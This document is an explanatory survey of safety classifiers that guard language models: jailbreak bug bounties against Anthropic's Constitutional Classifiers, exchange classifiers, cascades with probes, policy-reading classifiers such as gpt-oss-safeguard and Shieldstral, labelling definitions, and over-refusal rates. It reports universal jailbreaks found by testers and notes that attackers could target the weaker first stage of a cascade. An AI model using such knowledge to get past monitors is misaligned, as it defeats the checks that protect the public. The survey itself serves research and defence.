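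The team later retrained the classifiers with better methods and a smaller starting model. On the same sample, even fewer attacks succeeded, and the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. However, no bounty participant had tried to defeat this version.

According to Anthropic's 2025 blog post, 4.4% of the 10,000 automated attacks mentioned earlier succeeded against the chemical-weapons classifiers, compared with 86% against the model with safety training alone. The 86% is higher than the 14% for safety training in the bounty sample partly because the team had discarded automated attacks that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

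This test scored complete responses. Sharma and colleagues therefore also took the responses that only the output classifier had blocked and cut each one off at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold, to see what a user would already have read. A language model judged 117 of these shortened responses harmful, or 1.17% of all the attacks. Counting these as failures would raise the 4.4% to somewhat over 5%.

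People did better than the automated attacks. In Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, nobody succeeded for five days. Four participants then got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal method. The company did not update the classifiers during the week, though it could have done so with a real product.

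### Refusals and computing costs in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. Among 1,000 conversations that a language model had identified as about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers therefore added refusals about nine times as often in chemistry conversations as in the random sample.

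The team estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They took 1,000 exchanges from production traffic and priced the tokens that each classifier would read. Inputs averaged 19,323 tokens, presumably because they include earlier turns and attached documents, while responses averaged 607. Both classifiers used models of the same size, so the output classifier accounted for about 3% of the added cost. The team assumed that each classifier reads its text once, after the response is complete, and left out any extra cost of scoring a response as it appears.

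### The exchange classifier

In work later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone first, so the system can refuse before the model writes anything. If the prompt passes, the classifier scores the whole conversation, including the prompt, after each new batch of tokens. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" can therefore get a low score after a question about dough and a high score after a question about a weapon. Like the 2025 output classifier, the exchange classifier reuses stored computations to limit the compute that repeated checks need.

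Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, also worked well on exchanges without being trained specially for them. They don't explain why, but the instructions that Sharma and colleagues published for their input classifier suggest a reason. That classifier had to check whether any user or assistant turn requested or provided restricted information, explicitly including partial responses. In a long conversation, the input already contains the model's earlier replies, so scoring a prompt followed by half a response is close to the original task.

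Under the same instructions, a request for restricted information is enough for a flag, even if the model declines. The label then applies to the whole exchange and may be wrong for the response alone. A classifier that sees the prompt might also learn to ignore the response.

### Thirteen failures against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier with a version of the older design in another set of bounties, this time with eight questions. They set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. The older design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000.

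With so few failures, chance could have changed the rates considerably. The intervals below treat failures as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. The last two systems, described in the next part of this section, also judge the response together with the prompt.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
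| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The older design's failure rate was 2.1 times that of the exchange classifier, but the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 19. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. On its own, this comparison is weak evidence that seeing the prompt helps.

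Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If all four systems had the same failure rate, the older system would have had 13 or more of the 21 failures only about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence that the newer systems are more robust, but they differ from the older one in other ways besides access to the prompt. These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because one participant may send thousands of related queries, and a successful attack often builds on earlier failed attempts.

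The main comparison also involved two different models, with the older classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the 2025 results showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. In the bounty sample, safety training reduced successful attacks only from 16% to 14%. But that result concerns an earlier model, and Claude Opus 4 could have refused more of the attacks itself or answered the successful ones more fully.

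Classifier size is a more serious problem for the comparison. In the older design, a small internal model read the responses, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers catch more attacks. Some or all of the improvement could therefore have come from using a better model to check outputs rather than from showing it the prompt.

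Cunningham and colleagues also attribute the exchange classifier's higher compute use, about 50% more than the older pair's, to the larger model. The 2025 method of estimating compute would predict a much smaller increase, since reading 607 more tokens after a 19,323-token prompt adds little. Repeated checks during the response, which that method ignores, may account for much of the difference.

A cleaner test would train two classifiers of the same size on the same responses, show the prompt to only one of them, and use both to guard the same model. Neither Anthropic paper reports such a test. Mishra and colleagues later measured the effect of adding the response to the prompt (WildGuard's AUPRC, with no further training, rose from 0.041 to 0.615), but they didn't test a classifier that read the response alone, so their results don't show how much adding the prompt helps.

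Attacks on the exchange classifier may have taken more work. Four of the older design's 13 failures were universal, meaning they produced passing answers to all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The exchange classifier had one universal failure, which took 100 hours to find, but one case isn't enough to establish a typical time.

### Reducing the cost with a cascade

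A *cascade* uses a cheap classifier to check every exchange and an expensive one to check only those that look suspicious. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate its cost as

*C* = *C*₁ + *f* · *C*₂,

where *C*₁ is the cost of running the cheap classifier on everything, *C*₂ is the cost of doing the same with the expensive one, and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the expensive one. They ignore harmful traffic because they assume that there is very little of it.

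In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If *C*₂ is 1, the total is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of it, the same share that the paper reports. Replacing the first classifier with one that uses less compute would therefore save far more than passing on fewer exchanges.

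The first classifier uses less compute than the second, and its flags only lead to another check, so the team set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. On production traffic, the cascade refused 0.036% of queries, which was about one in 280 of those that reached the second classifier.

Attacks that the first classifier in a cascade misses never reach the second, which uses more compute. If the first passes on 98% of restricted exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches only 93.1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade could still do slightly better than the second classifier alone on a fixed set of examples. The two classifiers made different mistakes, so the first cleared some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. They warn that this advantage might disappear against attackers, who could look for inputs that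 the weaker first classifier reliably misses.

The cascade had five serious failures, almost exactly the same rate as the exchange classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that expert testers outside the bounty, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal attacks on the cascade. The bounty counts do not include these attacks. The failure rates of the earlier and later systems also aren't strictly comparable, because the team had by then replaced four of the eight bounty questions, raised the top payment to $35,000 and given participants sample questions with their rubrics.

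In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe takes the place of the cheap classifier, so *C*₁ is close to zero. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

If the probe's logit is +2 and the classifier's is −3, for example, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.44. The system keeps the probe's logit in the calculation because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do. On a collection of past attacks, the combination let fewer through than either one alone. The researchers chose the weights for that experiment on the same attacks they used to measure the result, which makes it look somewhat better than it should, although equal weights worked nearly as well.

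Cunningham and colleagues report these costs and refusal rates:

| System | Compute, with the older design as 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the older design. The probe and the cascade account for only part of that, because the newer Haiku classifier and other engineering improvements had already cut the cost of checking an exchange by a factor of about three. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

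Participants made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack that produced passing answers to all eight questions. The interval for the system's failure rate is too wide to show that the system is more robust than the exchange classifier or the first cascade, but it achieved a similar result with a small fraction of their compute.

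### Why 0.05% and 0.38% are different measures

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The calculation is correct, but the two figures measure different things.

The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues found when they compared results with and without the classifiers, so it excludes conversations that Claude would have refused anyway. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final system flagged, whether or not Claude would have refused them. The units also differ, since one conversation can contain many queries. If each conversation had ten queries, a system that flagged one query in every 1,000 would affect about 1% of conversations, provided the flags fell in different conversations.

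The policies and traffic had changed as well. The classifiers behind the 0.38% figure covered only chemical weapons, and the team tested them on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The final system was tuned separately and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It ran as a *shadow deployment*, recording its verdicts without acting on them.

The rates in the table above allow a fairer comparison, although they too come from different periods and different guarded models. The final system refused 0.050% of traffic and the older design 0.073%, a drop of about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused a smaller share than either. Small differences between these rates are weak evidence of classifier quality, because the team could raise or lower each rate by moving a threshold.

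Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but, like any block rate, it includes restricted exchanges that the system correctly flagged. The system would flag roughly 500 queries in a million, and an unknown number of those are harmless.

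## Definitions detailed enough to label by, 2025 to 2026

Classifiers learn from labels, and most published lists of restricted content define each category in a sentence or a paragraph. Konstantin Berlin and Adam Swanda of Cisco tested such definitions in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* and found that, for broad categories, they are too short to determine a label. They propose writing a long document for each category and having language models read all of it before labeling anything. OpenAI and Mistral have released classifiers that similarly read a policy every time they run.

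### How much a paragraph settles

Berlin and Swanda had one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations from HarmBench under six definitions of each category. Four were published definitions from OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, the AILuminate benchmark and the first Aegis dataset. The other two came from Cisco, one a paragraph and the other the long document. Four people also labelled the conversations using the long document.

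For hate speech, any two of these sources disagreed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, they disagreed on 209 to 587 per 1,000 (about 82 to 230 of the 392 conversations), and harassment fell in between. Hate speech can be defined in a sentence because it depends mostly on whether the text attacks people for a protected characteristic. Non-violent crime ranges from drug manufacture to hacking to copyright infringement, and a paragraph is too short to specify which of these count.

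Part of the disagreement is over which category an offence belongs in rather than whether it is harmful. The test set has about 100 questions like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" Piracy is a non-violent crime in Cisco's document, while AILuminate has a separate category for intellectual property. This difference alone could change about 255 labels per 1,000. It matters little to a service that blocks every category, but a good deal to one that switches some of them off, or to a developer who trains on one company's labels and tests on another's.

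*AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives more guidance than most lists. Its 12 categories are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, specialized advice and sexual content. Each definition describes both acceptable and unacceptable responses. A response may describe a crime, for example, but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" committing it.

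Annotators judge the response and use the prompt only as context. They allow general information that a search engine would return, unless the user shows malicious intent, but they don't allow a response that assembles available facts into a plan of action. They allow characters in a story, but not the model itself, to encourage a robbery. They accept medical, legal, financial and electoral advice if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct.

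The lists still give different answers. Suppose a user asks for a paragraph mocking a named mayor's record in office, and the model writes one that calls the mayor a lazy fool. A plain reading of the definitions gives these results:

| Definition | Relevant rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Harassment covers harassing language "towards any target" | Restricted |
| Llama Guard 3 | No harassment category; the nearest rules cover threats, intimidation and attacks on sensitive personal characteristics | Permitted |
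| AILuminate | Responses may demean people for their profession or political affiliation | Permitted |
| Cisco's document | Harassment needs a real target, hostile personal intent and sustained, coordinated or threatening behaviour | Permitted, unless the paragraph is part of a campaign |

OpenAI's definition is the shortest and broadest. An annotator who thinks insulting politicians is normal would probably ignore its wording and mark the paragraph as permitted. If the paragraph also falsely claimed that the mayor took bribes, AILuminate would restrict it as defamation.

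MLCommons has since separated scoring a response from deciding whether it breaks the rules. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), annotators now score each response separately for *legitimization* (roughly, whether it makes the harm seem acceptable) and *enablement* (roughly, whether it helps someone carry out the harm). A second document defines which scores count as a violation, so MLCommons can change the standard without rescoring the responses. Developers who borrow the 12 categories sometimes alter them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges them into seven so that each has enough training examples, but this loses some of the distinctions.

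### A document for each category

Cisco built its documents by merging the public description of each category with the workbook its reviewers used and the instructions inside its classification software. These sources sometimes contradicted one another, for example on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance is harassment. The team debated each contradiction and wrote down a ruling.

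Every document has the same ten parts, including a definition, a list of required elements with the inclusions and exclusions for each, types of behaviour, boundaries with neighbouring categories, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. Another part sets how readily to flag uncertain cases. For harassment, the instruction is to flag only when every required element is "unambiguously present".

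The labeller checks the elements in order and stops if one is missing. A request for a convincing bomb threat is not harassment, because it has no identifiable target, though another category might cover it. A request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs is harassment, because the classmate is a real target, the insults show hostile intent, and the document treats slurs as severe enough to count as targeting even without repetition.

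Each category has two yes-or-no labels. *Intent* records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and *content* records whether harmful material appeared. The labeller applies both to the whole conversation, since a harmless-looking reply can complete something harmful that built up over several turns. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model declines, the labeller marks intent "yes" and content "no". If a user asks for a summary of a public forum thread and the summary repeats abuse of a real person, the labeller marks intent "no" and content "yes".

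Harmful intent and harmful content need separate labels because classifier users may act on them differently. A consumer chatbot might block harmful content and take no action on intent alone. A company's security team might want a record of repeated attempts even when the model refused them all.

The content label covers harmful material anywhere in the conversation, including text the user pasted in, so it still isn't a label for the response alone. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that the model may not have failed in a conversation where both labels are positive. To train an output classifier on these labels, a developer would also need to record who introduced the material.

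The documents grow through repeated revision. Several models from different companies label the same production conversations, and a software agent finds the section that left each disagreement unresolved and drafts a change. A person accepts, edits or rejects the draft, and the models then label the same conversations again to check that the change worked. One change to the harassment document instructs models to label threats quoted in reporting or moderation as negative for content. Another instructs them to label intent as positive when a user supplies a threat and asks for help refining it.

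### Agreement between people and between models

To compare people with models, Berlin and Swanda took three of the four human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1), gave them all the same document, and counted the HarmBench conversations on which each trio was not unanimous:

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 | Approximate number of the 392 conversations |
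|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 118 and 33 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 17 and 15 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 9 and 5 |

Only the first row shows a large gap, and the piracy questions may explain most of it. In the example that Berlin and Swanda print, one annotator flagged the request for a free film and three didn't, although the document lists piracy as covered. They note 100 similar cases. If the trio disagreed on most of those, one misapplied rule accounts for most of the 118 conversations. The mistake is partly understandable, because the document also treats "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information.

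The table covers only the intent label, and the HarmBench examples are all requests. It therefore doesn't show whether models are also more consistent than people at labelling harmful content in a response, which is what an output classifier has to do.

The evidence on content comes from WildChat, where the comparison is between models. For each category, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's software suspected of harm and 1,000 that it considered clean. Six models labelled each one twice, first with the paragraph and then with the full document. The results, weighted to match real traffic, give the number of disagreements with Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations:

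| Model and category | Intent: paragraph | Intent: document | Content: paragraph | Content: document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, harassment | 22.9 | 0.4 | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, harassment | 24.1 | 1.0 | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1, non-violent crime | 6.2 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1, hate speech | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a 57-fold reduction, is the fall from 22.9 to 0.4 in the first row. The smallest reduction was a third, in disagreement between Gemini and Opus about hateful content.

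The 57-fold figure is also fragile, because a single disagreement among the 1,000 clean conversations would have reduced it to about 16-fold. Cisco's weighting assumes that 0.88% of conversations involve harassment, so one disagreement among the clean conversations should add about 1 to the rate, and one among the 200 suspected conversations only about 0.04. A rate of 0.4 then means no disagreements among the clean conversations and about nine among the suspected ones. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per 1,000.

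The improvement is probably real. By the same arithmetic, the paragraph produced at least 14 disagreements among the clean conversations. The document contains rulings for common causes of such disagreements, including fiction without a real victim and hostility toward the chatbot.

The frontier models still disagreed 191 times across the categories and labels. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and judged most of the cases ambiguous, with each model relying on a different provision of the same document. GPT-5.4 treated "how do people smoke meth?" as an attempt to get help with drug use, while Opus treated it as a request for information.

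### Why agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy

Three models can agree and all be wrong. The six models in the study come from three companies and were probably trained on much of the same text, so they may share biases about what counts as harmful. Cisco's loop can't find errors that all the models make, because it covers only conversations on which they differ. It also edits the documents until the models agree, so their later agreement is partly a measure of how well the editing worked. However, Berlin and Swanda used separate data for the final tests, and the results show that the rulings carry over to new conversations.

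A strict definition can raise agreement simply by producing fewer flags. If a document prohibited every flag, models that followed it would agree perfectly. The harassment document requires three elements and limits flags to clear cases, and as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under it. Nine disagreements among the suspected conversations would be many for so few positives.

In response, Berlin and Swanda report that models reading the full document came closer to expert adjudicators' decisions than models reading any shorter definition. They also examined all 91 cases in which the majority of annotators disagreed with the majority of models about intent. Annotators had often picked the single best category for a conversation instead of judging each category separately, so a conversation they had filed under financial harm got no label for non-violent crime. They had also flagged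 alarming language, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without checking for the elements the definition required.

This is reasonable evidence that the models follow the document more closely than the annotators do. A count of how many of the 91 cases the models got right would make it stronger. In five of the six annotator disputes that the paper prints, at least one annotator misapplied the document. The sixth, about denial of the Armenian genocide, shows a gap in the document.

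The experts judge by the document, so their agreement can't show that the document sets the boundary in the right place. The history of the harassment document suggests that it sometimes didn't. The first version excluded political criticism and missed 26 of about 40 HarmBench conversations labelled as harassment, including 23 that all four annotators had marked as harassment. Seventeen of the 26 asked for fabricated, defamatory claims about named politicians. After several rounds of changes, the labels still missed 48%.

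Cisco sells a product that detects harmful content, so Berlin and Swanda have a commercial interest in a method that replaces human labellers. Cisco has not released the documents because, it says, they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour. Outsiders therefore can't check the rulings or repeat the experiment with the same text.

### When the user supplied the harmful text

A translation or summary can contain restricted content that came from the user's text. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, measured how often models produce such responses. They had an uncensored model write answers to harmful questions and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. They then asked nine models to do nine ordinary tasks with these texts, including translating, polishing, summarizing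 and extending them.

When asked to translate the texts, the models gave harmful responses for an average of 51.2% of them. Per text, Qwen3 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.9 of the nine tasks, and Llama 3 on 0.18. The moderation service that had selected the texts also labeled the responses, and its labels matched human labels roughly 80% of the time on a sample. A faithful translation of a flagged text would usually be flagged too, so the result mostly shows how often the models complied with the request.

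Whether those responses were failures depends on the policy. Chu and colleagues think they were, and cite a professional code that requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows the model to transform text the user supplied even if the text contains hazardous information or sensitive personal data. The exception does not extend to sexual content involving minors.

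Cisco's rulings fall between these positions. Cisco labels a summary that repeats abuse from a forum as positive for content, even though the user did nothing wrong, but labels a threat quoted for a moderator as negative. None of AILuminate's eight principles for annotators mentions translation or summaries, so its annotators would have to apply the general rule against enabling harm.

That general rule works well in some cases. Someone who can't read a set of weapon instructions gains a great deal from a translation, while a moderator who already has an abusive thread only saves time with a summary. Because the same task can be restricted in one case and allowed in another, a blanket exception for supplied text is probably too broad for weapons, and a blanket prohibition is probably too broad for hate speech.

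An output-only classifier can't apply this kind of exception because its input doesn't show whether the model translated a passage or composed it. An exchange classifier can apply it, provided its training data includes the same passage both as a translation and as the model's own composition, with different labels.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained on labelled examples has to infer the rules from what the restricted examples have in common, because it is not given the policy itself. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an alternative. The operator gives the model a written policy and a text to classify, which can be a prompt, a response or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict.

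The release follows Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its labels under a given policy matched those of human experts. This teaches a model to apply policies in general, so it can also apply ones it has not seen.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the rules, and examples near the boundary. Its sample spam policy gives each text one label for what it depicts and another for what it requests, much as Cisco separates content from intent. The guide advises against words such as "usually" and gives 400 to 600 tokens as the best policy length, though the model can handle about 10,000.

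The 300-line document appears to conflict with that advice, but it brought the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the six models in the Cisco study, closer to Opus in every category. On harassment, its disagreements with Opus about content fell from 29.3 to 1.9 per 1,000. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small general-purpose model, still had 6.8 with the document. In 93% of the cases where Nano and Opus differed, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not, often because Nano matched a harmful word and ignored the exclusion that followed. Training a model specifically to read policies may therefore matter more than keeping the policy short.

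Applying several policies at once is harder. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for a test in which an answer counts only if the model labels a text correctly under every policy in its instructions:

| Model | All policies correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
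| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These scores understate how often the models are right on a single policy, because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per text, but if there were ten and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right on only 46.3% of texts. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation test set, where each verdict counts separately, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard have an F1 of 82.9%.

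The written reasoning helps an operator see which rule the model seems to have applied, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that don't match the policy the operator supplied.

### Shieldstral's yes-or-no questions

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter classifier from the French company Mistral that judges text and images against a policy it is given. The input has three fields: an instruction that sets how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the material to judge. The classifier answers with a single token, without writing any reasoning.

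To get a score, the software takes the model's values for "yes" and "no" and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

score = e^(*z*(yes)) / (e^(*z*(yes)) + e^(*z*(no))).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.10 and all other tokens a combined 0.60, the score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Llama Guard's method, which uses the plain probability of one token, would give 0.30. The default threshold is 0.5.

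The question format let Mistral combine datasets with incompatible categories. A text that one dataset labels "violence" and another labels only "unsafe" is a "yes" example for two different questions. The training set has about 54.1 million examples, of which 45.2 million come from public text datasets, 4.4 million are synthetic text and 4.5 million involve images. Each example pairs a question with some material, and the same material can appear under many questions, so there are fewer different texts than examples.

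Labels in public datasets are often wrong, so Mistral had another language model check them and removed the examples where the model's answer differed from the label. This removes mistakes, but probably also some difficult examples that people had labelled correctly.

Much of the data trains the classifier to distinguish similar categories. For the synthetic part, a language model rewrites a harmless text so that it falls into one category but not a similar one, and writes a question about each category. The same text about physical violence might appear once with a question about violence and the answer "yes", and once with a question about kidnapping and the answer "no". A classifier that outputs "yes" for any harmful text would get the second example wrong. The categories for the synthetic part form a tree with 73 endpoints.

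To test Shieldstral on unfamiliar rules, Mistral designed a second tree of 52 endpoints, with different names and boundaries, and had different language models write the test texts. In this test, the question stays the same and the text changes. For example, a question about physical violence comes with one text that describes physical violence and another that describes kidnapping. Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* also lists Nemotron-3.5-Safety, another model that reasons before answering, at 91.8%.

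Results on the two validation sets that Mistral used during development show which data made the difference:

| Version | F1 on Aegis2.0 | F1 on unfamiliar categories | Precision on unfamiliar categories | Recall on unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 88.5% | 61.1% | 90.8% | 46.0% |
| With synthetic text added | 87.1% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 95.0% |
| Final version | 88.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 85.7% |

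The final version blends the weights of the other two with those of a general-purpose Mistral model. Learning to follow new rules had slightly reduced accuracy on Aegis2.0, a standard test, and the blended model recovers most of that loss.

The F1 scores for unfamiliar categories should be compared with the score of a program that always answers "yes", rather than with zero. Before its safety training, the starting model never answered "yes" and was correct 37.8% of the time, so "yes" is the correct answer for about 62% of that validation set. Always answering "yes" would therefore give an F1 of about 77%, well above the score of the version trained on public data. If the final test has a similar mix, the scores of 91.3% and 94.1% are good, but closer to this baseline than they appear.

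The test is also easier in some ways than applying a real policy. Language models wrote the texts, and another model discarded those whose labels it disputed, which would tend to remove borderline cases. Each rule is also only a single question. The result shows that Shieldstral can apply a new category, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a policy with several hundred lines of exceptions.

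### Flexible rules and fixed ones

On standard text benchmarks, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b have the same average F1, 84.9%. The models differ less in computation per token than in size. Calvi and colleagues emphasize that Shieldstral is nearly seven times smaller, but according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the 20b model uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, compared with Shieldstral's 3 billion. Most of the 20b model's extra computation comes from its reasoning. A model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning has to run 300 more times before it reaches a verdict, while Shieldstral stops after one token.

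That delay makes a reasoning classifier poorly suited to checking a response at every token. OpenAI's system runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant material to Safety Reasoner, sometimes while the user is reading the response. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

Classifiers with fixed rules can also be more accurate. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. Fixed rules make sense for a policy that rarely changes and covers one narrow field, such as Anthropic's on chemical weapons. A classifier that can read the policy makes more sense when the policy differs between customers or has to be updated within days to cover a new kind of abuse.

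After writing a new rule, an operator still needs examples labelled under it to measure how often the classifier misapplies it, though far fewer than training a classifier would take. Scores may run higher or lower under the new rule than under an old one, so a threshold that wrongly flagged one response in 1,000 before may now wrongly flag five.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by training a small classifier on a large model's labels, as WildGuard was trained on GPT-4's, but with the large model following a detailed document. Berlin and Swanda intend their documents partly for this purpose. The small classifier uses little enough compute to run on every response, but a change to the document takes effect only after the developer relabels the data and retrains the classifier.

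## Output classifiers in released models, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers on the responses of the models they sell. They describe these classifiers in safety reports and in *system cards*, which developers publish with new models. The classifiers they describe in most detail mainly cover biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. The companies choose most of the tests themselves and leave out details that could help an attacker.

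### Anthropic's safeguards against weapons content

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Constitutional Classifiers check prompts and responses in real time and block restricted information. The report does not list the restricted subjects, because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal.

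Anthropic exempts some customers from these classifiers' restrictions. It vets each customer by hand, checking whether the organization is legitimate, complies with Anthropic's policies and keeps information secure. It also monitors how these customers use the model, partly because an attacker could steal an exempt customer's access key.

Before release, Anthropic tested the classifiers on several sets of examples:

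| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, public questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, altered with known attack techniques to make 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had drawn detailed answers | 98.3% |

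The first four tests counted a block on either the prompt or a sampled response, so their results don't show how much the output classifier caught. Many of the WMDP and VCT items that passed may have been permitted, because both sets leave out the most dangerous material and Anthropic did not expect to block all of either one. The figures for those two sets therefore don't measure recall. The many examples behind the 99.7% figure came from only 25 questions. The previous system had blocked 93.1% of the bounty attacks, so the new one missed about a quarter as many, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new system.

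Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, had a language model write variations on the older half, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deployment could take days. The false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier was blocking more general biology. Anthropic expected more examples of harmless advanced biology to help, which is also the purpose of the permitted half of its constitution.

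### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and uses other software. It launched with a two-stage system that checks all traffic, including the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final response. A fast topic classifier first decides whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor assigns it to a level of a taxonomy, and that level determines whether the user may see it.

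OpenAI was also building an access programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. The three main levels of the taxonomy apply to them differently:

| Level | Content | Ordinary users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Restricted | Restricted |
| High-risk dual use | Meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even for vaccine research | Restricted | Permitted |
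| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work | Permitted | Permitted |

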